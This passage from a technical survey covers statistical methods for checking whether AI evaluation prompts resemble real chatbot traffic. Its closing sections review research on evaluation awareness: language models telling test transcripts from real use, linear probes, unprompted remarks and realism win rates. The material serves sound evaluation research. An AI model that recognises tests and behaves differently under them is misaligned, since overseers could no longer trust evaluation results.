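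| Source | Size | Dates | How people came to be included | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | 1.04 million conversations | April 2023 to May 2024 | Accepted free ChatGPT access in return for sharing | Yes |
| WildChat-4.8M | Nearly 4.7 million conversations | 2023 to July 2025 | As above | Yes |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | April to August 2023 | Visited a site for trying out models | Yes |
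| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations | April 2023 to October 2025 | Published a share link | Yes |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | 1.5 million conversations | To July 2025 | Had a consumer ChatGPT account | No |
| ATLAS | 14.65 million interactions | 6 to 19 April 2026 | Used one of three Google products | No |

### How far WildChat is from ordinary use

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) measured WildChat's skew by comparing it with the logs of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mainstream chatbot. They followed about 12,000 Copilot users from April to September 2024 and compared them with WildChat users up to August 2024. A language model labelled each conversation with one of nine purposes and one of 30 topics.

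Copilot's heavy users, those active on at least 26 days, asked for more help with programming and writing and asked less about travel and shopping than its light users, who were active on ten days or fewer. WildChat users more closely resembled the heavy users, even if they appeared on only a few days. The researchers compared the groups using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. For topics, the divergence between WildChat users and Copilot's light users was 0.28, compared with 0.19 for its heavy users. For the purposes of requests, the figures were 0.34 and 0.26.

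Their topic shares also allow a calculation of TV. Among light users, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat and 3.5% of Copilot, programming 14.5% and 5.1%, and computers and electronics 2.9% and 9.5%. Over all 30 topics, TV is 0.32, so a classifier given only the topic could distinguish these two samples of real traffic with a balanced accuracy of 0.66. A test set that exactly matched the topics of Copilot's light users would still give 0.66 when compared with WildChat. A test set drawn at random from WildChat would be indistinguishable from WildChat, but its TV from Copilot's light users would still be 0.32. This second risk is a practical one because researchers have built benchmarks, including WildBench, from WildChat.

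In the same table, Copilot's light and heavy users are 0.15 apart by topic. With that gap, a sample of users and a sample of messages would be about 0.10 apart in the earlier example, where heavy users made up 5% of people and 72% of messages.

Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat is skewed towards highly proficient "power" users. Their evidence is strong on topics and purposes but weaker on proficiency. Their evidence on proficiency rests partly on labels for whether users completed their tasks, and two human annotators agreed on those labels only 62% of the time. The labels also seem to reflect whether the user had a definite task. Copilot isn't a neutral standard for comparison either, because it is part of a search engine and nearly half of its conversations were still simple factual look-ups at the end of the study.

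In WildChat, 39% of conversations share their first 500 characters with at least 99 others, which suggests that programs sent them. A single script, which has the model play a character called Zexy in a gaming group's chat, accounts for more than 200,000 conversations. Most of the highest-volume scripts arrived in bursts after August 2024. An evaluator testing a chat product should remove the scripted conversations. If other companies' software will call the model, the sample should include scripted traffic, though probably not these scripts in these proportions.

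### What people ask for

Most recent chatbot traffic has little to do with the tasks in well-known benchmarks. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, reports that about 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work and that three quarters of conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked for a task such as drafting to be done in 40%, and expressed themselves in 11%. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, less than a third of its share among WildChat's light users.

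Iscenko and colleagues at Google found that more than 86% of conversational use took place outside work. Government services and civic obligations came up almost 20 times as often as expected from the time people spend on them. Only about a third of requests were in English. An English-only test set is therefore at least 0.67 from this traffic in total variation distance, and a classifier that only recognised English would reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.83. An evaluator who cares only about English-speaking users should restrict the traffic sample to English before running the check.

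Two features of ATLAS limit its use as a reference. It has no task-level data on paid use of the developer interface, so it probably understates professional work. Google also discarded every group of similar requests that came from fewer than ten users, which removed the rare requests that a stress test is meant to cover.

Published task shares also depend heavily on method. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker ten tasks typical of their occupation and asked which of them they used AI for. They compared the answers with chat logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft across 332 work activities. The correlation between the survey and the logs was 0.11 for OpenAI, 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.10 for Microsoft, where 1 is perfect agreement.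 Correlations between the companies' logs were similarly low, from 0.08 to 0.38.

A few activities account for most of the disagreement. "Edit written materials or documents" made up 15.1% of the OpenAI chats but 0.1% of AI use in the survey. Bick and colleagues say this is because a classifier has no access to the user's occupation. When a lawyer asks for help with the wording of a contract, the survey counts it as drafting a legal document, but a classifier given only a paragraph and a request to improve it will label the task as editing.

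The unit of counting matters as well. OpenAI labelled single messages, while Anthropic and Microsoft labelled whole conversations. Bick and colleagues write a task's share of chats as

$$c_t = \frac{\omega_t\, a_t\, n_t}{C},$$

where $\omega_t$ is the task's share of all work, $a_t$ is the share of that work for which people use AI, $n_t$ is the number of chats it takes to help with the task once, and $C$ is the total number of chats. If one task takes ten messages and another takes one, the first will look ten times as common in a count of messages, even if people do both equally often.

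Logs are still a suitable source for judging transfer. They contain the requests a model has to handle, whatever job lies behind them, and a survey of jobs doesn't. But an evaluator should label the test prompts and the traffic with the same classifier, rather than label only the test prompts and compare the result with shares that another company published. When Bick and colleagues merged the 332 activities into nine broad groups, the correlation between the OpenAI and Anthropic logs rose from 0.38 to 0.94, so much of the disagreement came from the fine labels.

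### Comparing traffic with traffic

Even a perfect sample of current traffic differs from next month's. Before interpreting the main result, an evaluator should train the same kind of classifier to separate two samples of traffic from different weeks, as Lu and colleagues did with road scenes. The product, filters, sampling method and sample sizes should be the same as in the main comparison. The result shows how separable ordinary drift makes two samples of traffic.

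Suppose the classifier tells two weeks of traffic apart with a balanced accuracy of 0.56. If it reaches 0.58 between the test set and traffic, it has found little more difference there than between the two weeks. If it reaches 0.85, weekly drift does not explain the difference. If the two weeks are easy to tell apart, an evaluation score that holds for one week may not hold for the next, even with a well-chosen test set.

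The interval between the samples should match how long people will rely on the score. Over six months in 2024, the share of Copilot conversations that were simple look-ups or attempts to reach a website fell from 67.7% to 50.9%. That is a TV of at least 0.17, so a classifier could reach a balanced accuracy of 0.58 from this difference alone. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users hardly changed their habits and that newcomers with different habits caused most of the shift. Traffic will therefore probably drift faster for a product that is gaining users quickly than for one with a settled audience.

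One pair of weeks isn't enough, because a holiday, a product launch or a single automated script can make a week unusual. Comparing several pairs gives a range of results. Splitting one week's traffic at random and running the classifier on the two halves also helps, because the classifier should do no better than chance. If it does better, the procedure is flawed.

The baseline can't show whether the source is skewed. A classifier might barely be able to tell apart two weeks of WildChat from the same season, but both weeks would still contain far more creative writing than an ordinary chatbot's traffic.

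## Running the two-sample test

With a test set and a sample of traffic in hand, an evaluator can run the *classifier two-sample test*, which compares a classifier's accuracy with what luck alone would produce. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe it in five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of prompts from the two sources and label each prompt with its source.
2. Shuffle the prompts and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
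3. Train a classifier on the training part. All tuning belongs here, including the choice between rival classifiers.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare this accuracy with the range that chance would give if the sources were identical.

For the last step, suppose the sources really are identical. Each held-out answer is then a coin toss, and the accuracy on $n$ held-out prompts approximately follows the normal distribution $N(1/2,\ 1/(4n))$, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. The number of standard deviations above chance is

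$$z = 2\sqrt{n}\,\big(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

A $z$ above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level, because identical sources would produce one that high in only 5% of runs.

A *permutation test* finds the chance range by simulation instead. The evaluator shuffles the source labels, recomputes the accuracy and repeats this $B$ times. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this high if the sources were identical, and its estimate is

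$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with an accuracy at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

Shuffling only the held-out labels is quick because the classifier isn't retrained. In *L-C2ST*, Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023) shuffle all the labels and train a new classifier after each shuffle. This requires $B$ extra training runs, but it also works for statistics whose chance distribution has no simple formula, and for cross-validation, where every prompt is held out in turn.

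Taking equal numbers wastes data when the test set has 500 prompts and traffic has millions. Grosso, Letizia and colleagues (2024), in *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing*, keep the larger sample, weight the training so that both classes count equally, and measure balanced accuracy. If the sources are identical and the classifier answers "test" about half the time, the standard deviation of balanced accuracy is

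$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{1/n_{\text{test}} + 1/n_{\text{traffic}}}.$$

With 250 held-out prompts from each source, the standard error of balanced accuracy for a classifier at chance is 0.022. Increasing the traffic sample to 1,250 prompts lowers it to 0.017, but unlimited traffic would only lower it to 0.016. Grosso and colleagues, who work on particle physics, also found little benefit beyond a five-to-one ratio between the sample sizes.

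### What the classifier reads

The simplest input is how many times each word appears in a prompt. A classifier on word counts needs little training data, and its weights show which words it relies on. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small neural network to separate conference papers on Bayesian inference from papers on statistical learning theory. It succeeded in all 500 trials with only 138 held-out papers. Stems such as "markov" and "carlo" marked the Bayesian papers, while "hilbert" and "norm" marked the others. Word counts ignore order, so "the test fails after the build" and "the build fails after the test" look the same to the classifier.

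An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a pretrained network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings capture topic and paraphrase better than word counts do, but Bischoff and colleagues point out that different inputs can have the same embedding. A text embedding may lose typing errors, layout or exact numbers, and many embedding models cut off long prompts. A classifier that uses embeddings may therefore miss a difference such as a missing line at the end of a bug report.

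Fine-tuning a language model on the raw text puts the fewest limits on what the classifier can detect. It also needs the most training prompts, and with too few, it may do no better than chance where a simpler classifier would have succeeded. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the choice as a trade-off, since flexible classifiers find more patterns but leave fewer prompts for the held-out set. An evaluator can also ask a language model to sort the prompts without training it, but this has other problems.

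The opposite danger is that a flexible classifier tells the two samples apart by a trivial difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab first compared real photographs with computer-generated ones pixel by pixel. Their classifiers separated the two almost perfectly for every image generator, however good its pictures looked, because all the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. When they switched to features from a network trained on natural photographs, the test could rank the generators. An evaluator can likewise choose features that leave out differences with no plausible effect on the score.

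Many small differences can also add up to high accuracy. Bischoff and colleagues shifted every dimension of a data set by a quarter of a standard deviation and varied the number of dimensions. The best possible classifier is right 55% of the time with one dimension, 73% with 25 independent dimensions, and 89% with 100. Prompts have far more than 100 measurable features, so high accuracy doesn't require any single large difference. Accuracy also can't rank test sets that the classifier separates from real traffic 100% of the time. In another experiment by the same group, a classifier perfectly separated real handwritten digits from both a crude imitation and a visibly better one.

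The evaluator should choose the classifier before looking at the held-out results. Someone who tries ten useless classifiers and reports the best has about a 40% chance of a "significant" result, if the ten make independent errors.

### Sample size and the size of the difference

Suppose one evaluator's classifier has an accuracy of 0.56 on 400 held-out prompts, and another's has an accuracy of 0.51 on 20,000. Both sets are half test prompts and half real traffic.

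| | 400 prompts | 20,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Standard deviation under chance | 0.025 | 0.0035 |
| $z$ | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| p-value | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 95% confidence interval for accuracy | 0.511 to 0.609 | 0.503 to 0.517 |
| Lower bound on total variation distance (TV), with interval | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) | 0.02 (0.01 to 0.03) |

The result from 20,000 prompts is stronger evidence of a difference, but the difference is smaller. If both classifiers were the best possible and a model's scores varied by up to 30 points between types of prompt, the difference in prompt mix could shift the average score by at most 3.6 points at an accuracy of 0.56 and at most 0.6 points at 0.51. An evaluator who went by the p-values would worry more about the test set with the smaller possible shift.

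A p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the size of the sample, and anyone with access to logs can shrink it by collecting more traffic. The accuracy itself doesn't grow in this way, apart from what the classifier gains from extra training data. Evaluators should therefore report the accuracy $b$ with its confidence interval, which is approximately

$$b \pm 1.96\sqrt{b(1-b)/n}.$$

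With 400 prompts, the interval is wide enough to include both a trivial difference and one that could matter.

A result that isn't significant needs the same care. The *power* of a test is its probability of detecting a difference that exists. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive a formula for it, which at the 5% level gives these sample sizes for 80% power:

| True accuracy of the trained classifier | Held-out prompts needed |
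|---|---|
| 0.60 | 150 |
| 0.55 | 620 |
| 0.52 | 3,900 |
| 0.51 | 15,500 |

If the classifier's true accuracy is 0.51, a test on 400 prompts has only an 11% chance of detecting the difference. Grosso and colleagues warn against dismissing an accuracy near 0.5, because in a large sample even a small excess over 0.5 can be very unlikely to arise by chance.

### Statistics with more power

Accuracy discards information because it treats a confident answer and a near-guess alike. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) calculated the resulting loss of power for two bell-shaped distributions that differ only in their means. As the data and the number of dimensions grow, the power of a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy improves at the best possible rate, but with a worse constant. When the difference is weak, their formulas imply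 that the accuracy test needs about 2.5 times as many items as the best direct test.

For the formulas below, let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the test prompts and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the traffic prompts.

One remedy is to compare the classifier's average confidence on the two samples. If $f$ is the classifier's score before it becomes a yes-or-no answer, with positive values for "test" and negative ones for "traffic", the statistic is

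$$T_{\text{conf}} = \Big|\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i f(x_i) - \tfrac{1}{m}\sum_j f(y_j)\Big|.$$

This helps most when a few prompts are unmistakable and the rest are ambiguous.

Kim, Lee and Lei (2018), in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*, work with the estimated probability $\hat m(z)$ that a prompt $z$ came from the test set. If the sources are identical, the right estimate for every prompt is the overall share of test prompts, $\hat\pi$. Their statistic is the average squared distance from that share over all $N = n + m$ prompts:

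$$T_{\text{reg}} = \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat m(z_i) - \hat\pi\big)^2.$$

The formula handles unequal sample sizes through $\hat\pi$. It doesn't use each prompt's source, so shuffling the labels after training wouldn't change it. The evaluator has to shuffle the labels first and then retrain. For two distributions with different means, Kim, Lee and Lei prove that a linear version matches the power of the optimal test when the difference is small. Their approach also extends to local tests, which find where two samples differ.

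A further option uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a prompt is under one source than under the other. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, note that a classifier's predicted odds equal this ratio times a known constant. Grosso and colleagues train a function $g$ to estimate the ratio's logarithm and compute

$$T_{\text{LR}} = 2\Big[\sum_i g(x_i) - \tfrac{n}{m}\sum_j \big(e^{g(y_j)} - 1\big)\Big].$$

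In their comparisons, mostly on particle-physics problems, this statistic was generally more sensitive than accuracy. The classifier is trained and evaluated on all the data, so the statistic is large even when the two sources are identical. To find the range expected by chance, they rerun the whole procedure on artificial samples from the reference distribution. An evaluator with plenty of traffic could do the same by drawing many imitation test sets from the logs, each the size of the real one.

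*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) needs no classifier. It starts from a *kernel* $k$, a function that measures how similar two items are. For embeddings, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel $k(x, y) = \exp(-\lVert x - y\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. The estimate is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{mean} k(x_i, x_{i'}) + \operatorname{mean} k(y_j, y_{j'}) - 2\operatorname{mean} k(x_i, y_j),$$

where the means run over pairs of different prompts. If the sources are identical, a test prompt is on average as similar to traffic as to another test prompt, and the terms cancel. The result depends on the width $\sigma$. If it is tiny, no two prompts count as similar, and if it is huge, they all do. Both extremes push MMD towards zero. The usual default for $\sigma$ is the median distance between prompts. With a fixed kernel there is nothing to train, so every prompt can go into the test. This suits small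 samples and broad differences that the embedding captures well.

A fixed kernel does badly when the relevant differences vary from one region of the data to another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, therefore train the kernel:

$$k_\omega(x, y) = \big[(1 - \epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi_\omega(x), \phi_\omega(y)) + \epsilon\big]\,q(x, y).$$

Here $\phi_\omega$ is a neural network that extracts features, $\kappa$ and $q$ are Gaussian kernels on the features and the raw input, and $\epsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1 that ensures the raw input always has some effect on the combined kernel. The method uses half the data to choose the settings $\omega$ that maximise $\text{MMD}^2/\sigma_{\text{MMD}}$, where $\sigma_{\text{MMD}}$ measures the estimate's sampling variability, and the other half to run a permutation test. Classifier accuracy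 is nearly a special case of MMD, because a kernel that records only the classifier's yes-or-no outputs gives an MMD of $|\text{accuracy} - 1/2|$.

The table shows how often each method detected a difference in three of their experiments.

| Method | Real and generated digits, 400 each | Particle collisions, 3,000 each | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, about 1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 65% | 26% | 45% |
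| Classifier confidence | 71% | 40% | 53% |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 36% | 38% | 32% |
| MMD, learned kernel | nearly 100% | 40% | 74% |

The accuracy test sometimes did better than the confidence test. With 5,000 collisions, the accuracy test detected the difference in 59% of runs and the confidence test in 45%. None of these data sets contains text, so the ranking could be different for prompts.

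CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small labelled photographs, and Recht and colleagues collected a new version of it, CIFAR-10.1. Image classifiers did substantially worse on the new photographs. Yet when Recht and colleagues ran what was in effect an accuracy test, checking whether a classifier could tell the two sets apart, they found no significant difference. The test therefore gave no warning of the drop in scores, although a more powerful test could usually distinguish the sets.

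Balanced accuracy and AUROC are easier to interpret than MMD, even when MMD gives a more powerful test, because they convert into bounds on TV and therefore on the score gap. An MMD of 0.03 gives no such bound unless we know how the score relates to the kernel. It is therefore sensible to use a learned kernel or a regression test to detect differences in small samples, and balanced accuracy or AUROC to report how large those differences are.

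### Testing against a tolerance

Two sources are seldom exactly alike, so it is more useful to test whether their difference exceeds a tolerance than whether it is zero. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) defines such a test, in which a result that isn't significant should be read as "within tolerance" and not as "identical". (Strictly, it means only that the data haven't shown the tolerance to be exceeded.)

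The tolerance should depend on the decision the evaluation informs. Suppose a buyer can accept a 5-point score gap caused by differences in the mix of prompts, and the model's scores range over 30 points between types of prompt. The gap is at most 30 × TV, so a TV of up to 5/30, or 0.167, is acceptable. The best possible balanced accuracy at that distance is 0.583. The earlier results, 0.56 on 400 prompts and 0.51 on 20,000, are both below this, although both tests rejected the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical.

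Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, give a tolerance test based on AUROC. They built it to judge classifiers, by testing whether another classifier can tell real labels from labels drawn from the first one's predictions. The statistic carries over to prompts. Let $T$ be the classifier's AUROC on the held-out prompts. If $\delta$ is the largest acceptable excess of the best AUROC over 0.5, the evaluator concludes that the difference is too large when

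$$\frac{T - \tfrac{1}{2} - \delta}{\text{SE}} > z_{1-\alpha},$$

where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645 at the 5% level and SE is the standard error of $T$. Chen and Lei's own formula for SE is for paired samples. Prompts aren't paired, so the evaluator needs the standard two-sample version,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(a_i)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(b_j)}{m},$$

where $a_i$ is the share of traffic prompts that score below test prompt $i$, $b_j$ is the share of test prompts that score above traffic prompt $j$, and $n$ and $m$ count only held-out prompts.

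An evaluator needn't fix $\delta$ in advance. Chen and Lei also report the smallest tolerance that the test doesn't reject,

$$\delta_{\min} = \max\!\big(0,\ T - \tfrac{1}{2} - z_{1-\alpha}\,\text{SE}\big).$$

Suppose $T$ is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.02. Then $\delta_{\min}$ is 0.167, so the best AUROC is at least 0.667 with 95% confidence. For the buyer above, a TV of 0.167 allows an AUROC of up to 0.653, so $\delta$ is 0.153. The observed AUROC exceeds this limit with a $z$ of 2.35, so the buyer can no longer guarantee that the mix moves the score by at most 5 points, although the actual gap may still be smaller than that.

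Chen and Lei use the data more fully by dividing it into, say, five parts, training on four and scoring the fifth, then rotating and averaging the five results. The usual normal approximation holds if the classifier is stable, meaning that replacing one training item barely changes its output. In simulations, this version gave false alarms in 3.6% to 5.2% of runs with no real difference, at a nominal rate of 5%, and it detected real differences more often than a single half-and-half split did. A fine-tuned language model may not be stable enough for this version, but a single split doesn't require stability.

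None of this can show that a test set is close to traffic, because $\delta_{\min}$ is only a lower bound. An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the samples are too far apart and looks for evidence against it. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) does this with MMD and allows unequal sample sizes. With a fixed kernel, the data can bound MMD from above as well as from below. But a small MMD limits the score gap only if the score varies smoothly with whatever the kernel measures. With a kernel on topic embeddings, two sets of bug reports could pass as equivalent even if only one set stated what the program should do.

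### Errors and their signs

The formulas assume that held-out prompts are independent of one another and of the training prompts. A random split breaks this assumption if it puts near-duplicates, or messages from the same user, in both the training and held-out sets. The classifier can then recognise a person's project or a script's opening line instead of anything general about traffic. This is almost certain to happen in WildChat because it contains many scripted conversations. The evaluator should therefore report accuracy from a split grouped by user, conversation or template. If that accuracy is lower than with a random split, it is a sign of this problem.

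Grouping also affects the standard error. Suppose the 400 held-out prompts in the earlier example include 200 messages from 20 users, ten from each, and the classifier gets all of a user's messages right or all of them wrong. The standard error then rises from 0.025 to 0.059, and $z$ falls from 2.4 to 1.0. A permutation test has to keep each user's messages together when it shuffles, or it will understate how much accuracy varies by chance, as the 0.025 figure does.

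Duplicates can push accuracy down as well. If the same prompt occurs once in the test set and once in traffic, and the split puts one copy in the training data and the other in the held-out data, a classifier that memorised the first will mislabel the second. Accuracy well below 0.5 is therefore a reason to look for duplicates and should not be taken as evidence that the sources match.

Formatting differences introduced by the data pipeline can let the classifier separate test prompts from traffic even when their content is similar. For example, test prompts may end with a line break that the logging software strips from traffic, or traffic may contain HTML codes in place of quotation marks. Typical signs of this problem are near-perfect accuracy from a very simple classifier, large weights on spaces or symbols, and the same high accuracy for test sets that have little in common. As a control,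 the evaluator can pass half of a traffic sample through the software that prepares the test prompts, then train a classifier to tell the two halves apart. Any accuracy above chance in this control comes from the pipeline.

If ordinary accuracy is high but balanced accuracy is near 0.5, unequal class sizes are inflating the ordinary accuracy. The classifier then needs retraining with the two classes weighted equally.

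Results can also change with the random seed, which sets the classifier's starting weights and the order of its training data. Liu and colleagues repeated their whole procedure ten times for this reason. The evaluator should first vary only the seed, then vary the split as well. With 400 held-out prompts, a standard deviation of about 0.025 between splits is ordinary sampling error. If accuracy ranges from 0.50 to 0.62 across seeds on a single split, the training is unstable, and the usual remedy is more training data or a simpler classifier. The evaluator should report the median and range over seeds, because the best run overstates accuracy. Averaging many runs on the same held-out prompts doesn't remove the sampling error from those prompts.

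## Using a language model as the classifier

Instead of training a classifier, an evaluator can show a language model each prompt and ask whether it comes from a test. Often they ask the same model they are evaluating. A trained classifier may separate test prompts from real traffic by a stray line break that has no effect on that model. The model's own answers show which differences it can detect and could therefore react to, if being tested changes its behaviour.

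Most researchers who use a language model as the classifier compare transcripts, which are full records of conversations, including the evaluated model's replies and any tool results. They use four methods.

| Instrument | What the evaluator needs | What it measures | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question about each transcript | Ordinary access to the model | Whether the model can tell when asked | Wording of the question, style of the replies |
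| Linear probe | The model's internal activations | Whether activations differ between tests and real use | Layout of the test prompts |
| Unprompted remarks | Readable reasoning | How often the model brings up being tested | Recognition that leaves no trace in the text |
| Realism win rate | Real transcripts to pair with test ones | Whether the model can tell them apart side by side | Order and layout of the pair |

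### Asking about each transcript

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) established the usual method in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, where the model works through a task with tools. Li and colleagues cite these figures and mention a later study in which several ways of questioning models gave different results on the same data.

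Their own benchmark, EvalDetectBench, uses the same approach but updates much of the data. It has 746 transcripts, 413 from 29 test sets and 333 from real use. A judge reads a transcript and answers up to five binary questions, such as whether the interaction serves a real workflow or a test. The transcript's score is the share of answers that are "evaluation". The 12 judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judges each did better than their company's older ones, so models released since then would probably do better still.

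Li and colleagues also found two faults in how researchers had been measuring this. One is that the scores depend on which model wrote the replies in the real transcripts. They had six models each judge real coding sessions from all six. Which model had written a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, when it should have explained none because all the transcripts were real. Every judge rated the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use.

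An evaluator can easily mistake this effect for a difference between tests and traffic. If the real sample consists of sessions with Claude and the test transcripts contain replies by a GPT model, a judge could separate the two by the models' writing styles, even if the prompts were identical. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell real users from simulated ones. It separated the conversations perfectly when they included the assistants' replies, because different assistants had written the replies in each set, so the researchers then kept only the users' messages.

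Rewriting the last few replies doesn't solve the problem. When Li and colleagues removed up to nine messages from the end of each transcript and had the judge write new ones, the identity of the original writer still explained at least 8.4% of the variance. They recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own model family, and offer a statistical correction for when that isn't possible. An evaluator who only wants to compare prompts can leave the replies out.

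The other fault is using one set of questions for every judge. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 at a reasonable cost and used them for all their models. Li and colleagues searched a pool of 20 questions for the best set for each judge, using a fifth of the transcripts for the search. This raised the AUROC by up to 0.08, but three of the six judges they examined did not improve. With a fixed set, one model can seem worse than another at spotting tests only because the questions suit it less.

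The wording of the question can reverse the verdict. GPT-5.4 read transcripts from a version of SWE-bench and from GDPval, a test set of professional tasks. When asked whether the motivation was to accomplish something practical or to measure the model's performance, it almost always chose the practical answer, with scores between 0.00 and 0.05. When asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from production, it favored the benchmark answer, with scores above 0.89. Both answers are reasonable, because fixing a bug is a practical task and these bugs came from a test set. An evaluator who asked only the first question would conclude that the tests look like real work.

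A question that mentions evaluation may also make the judge more inclined to answer "evaluation". The AUROC depends only on how the transcripts rank, so it stays the same if the question raises every score equally but changes if the question mostly raises the scores of ambiguous real transcripts. Li and colleagues treat performance on the direct question as an upper limit on what a model would notice unasked, but that holds only if the questions draw out everything the model can detect and the model answers honestly. Nobody has tested whether it answers honestly.

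### Activations and unprompted remarks

A linear probe avoids asking anything. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of short texts. One text in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. Let $a(x)$ be the list of activations at one layer of the network when the model reaches the end of text $x$. Then

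$$v = \tfrac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big[a(x_i^{\text{real}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\big], \qquad \text{score}(x) = \frac{a(x)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A new prompt gets a high score if its activations lie in the "real user" direction. The researchers tested this on six open-weight models, using WildChat prompts as real use and prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, as tests. In every model, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, though this somewhat overstates performance because it is the best result from many layers. At some layers the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning the direction learned from the 16 pairs tended to give test prompts higher scores than real ones.

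*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports an AUROC of 0.829 for its best probe on Llama-3.3-70B. A slightly weaker probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for the number of special characters, so that probe wasn't just measuring either of those.

A prompt's format includes more than its length and special characters, though. Benchmark prompts also tend to share a standard layout, which a probe can learn to recognise. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), which studied a smaller Llama model, warns that probes may overstate how well models recognise the context they are in. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes related work that addresses this by training the probe on pairs where format and context vary separately. A probe trained this way still found a signal of context. A layout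 cue is a real difference between a test set and traffic, but rewriting the prompts could remove it.

Unprompted remarks are the most natural evidence, because nobody has to ask the model anything or look inside it, but they are rare. Heidari and colleagues had each of their six models reply three times to 1,000 MASK prompts, and a judge looked for any sign that the model had recognised a test. For every model, at least 93.9% of replies contained none. The probe's score barely predicted which prompts would draw a remark. The correlation was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them a random direction did at least as well. However, pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side of the probe's direction did make remarks more common.

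A low rate of remarks is therefore weak evidence that a test set passes for traffic. Sometimes evaluators can't see the model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found no such remarks by GPT-5, but it had no access to that model's reasoning. The count also depends on the judge. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, compared several judges with a human who had rated 65 transcripts for such remarks. When each judge scored only this quality, Claude Opus 5's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the human's, and GPT-5.4's only 0.25.

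A model's remarks are more useful for diagnosis than for measurement. If a model writes that a file name looks made up, for example, the evaluator knows what to fix.

### Comparing transcripts in pairs

An evaluator shows a judge a test transcript and a real one and asks which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript. It is 50% if the judge can't tell the two apart.

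This number is closely related to the AUROC. If a judge scores each transcript separately and picks the one with the more realistic score, its AUROC is exactly 1 minus the win rate. A judge that compares the two directly can't do better than the best classifier's AUROC, provided the transcripts in each pair are independent draws. The earlier lower bound on total variation distance therefore carries over:

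$$\text{TV} \ge 1 - \sqrt{2 \times \text{win rate}}.$$

A win rate of 10% implies a distance of at least 0.55, and a win rate of 2% implies at least 0.80, before allowing for sampling error.

Ahlqvist and colleagues measured win rates for Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and simulates the computer system around the model being tested. They paired Petri's transcripts with 40 real ones, half from WildChat and half from coding sessions, and used the tested model as the judge. The win rate was 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. These models can easily tell Petri's tests from the real transcripts, but some of the difference is deliberate because Petri's scenarios are mostly stress tests.

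In a separate run, the win rate for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was 66%. Haiku could detect some difference between the two groups but tended to mislabel which was which, so the high win rate did not mean the tests were more realistic than real traffic. An evaluator who reads every win rate above 50% as success would miss this. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study of simulated users for coding agents, instead reports how far the judge's accuracy is from 50% in either direction. On that scale, Haiku's result is 16 points from chance.

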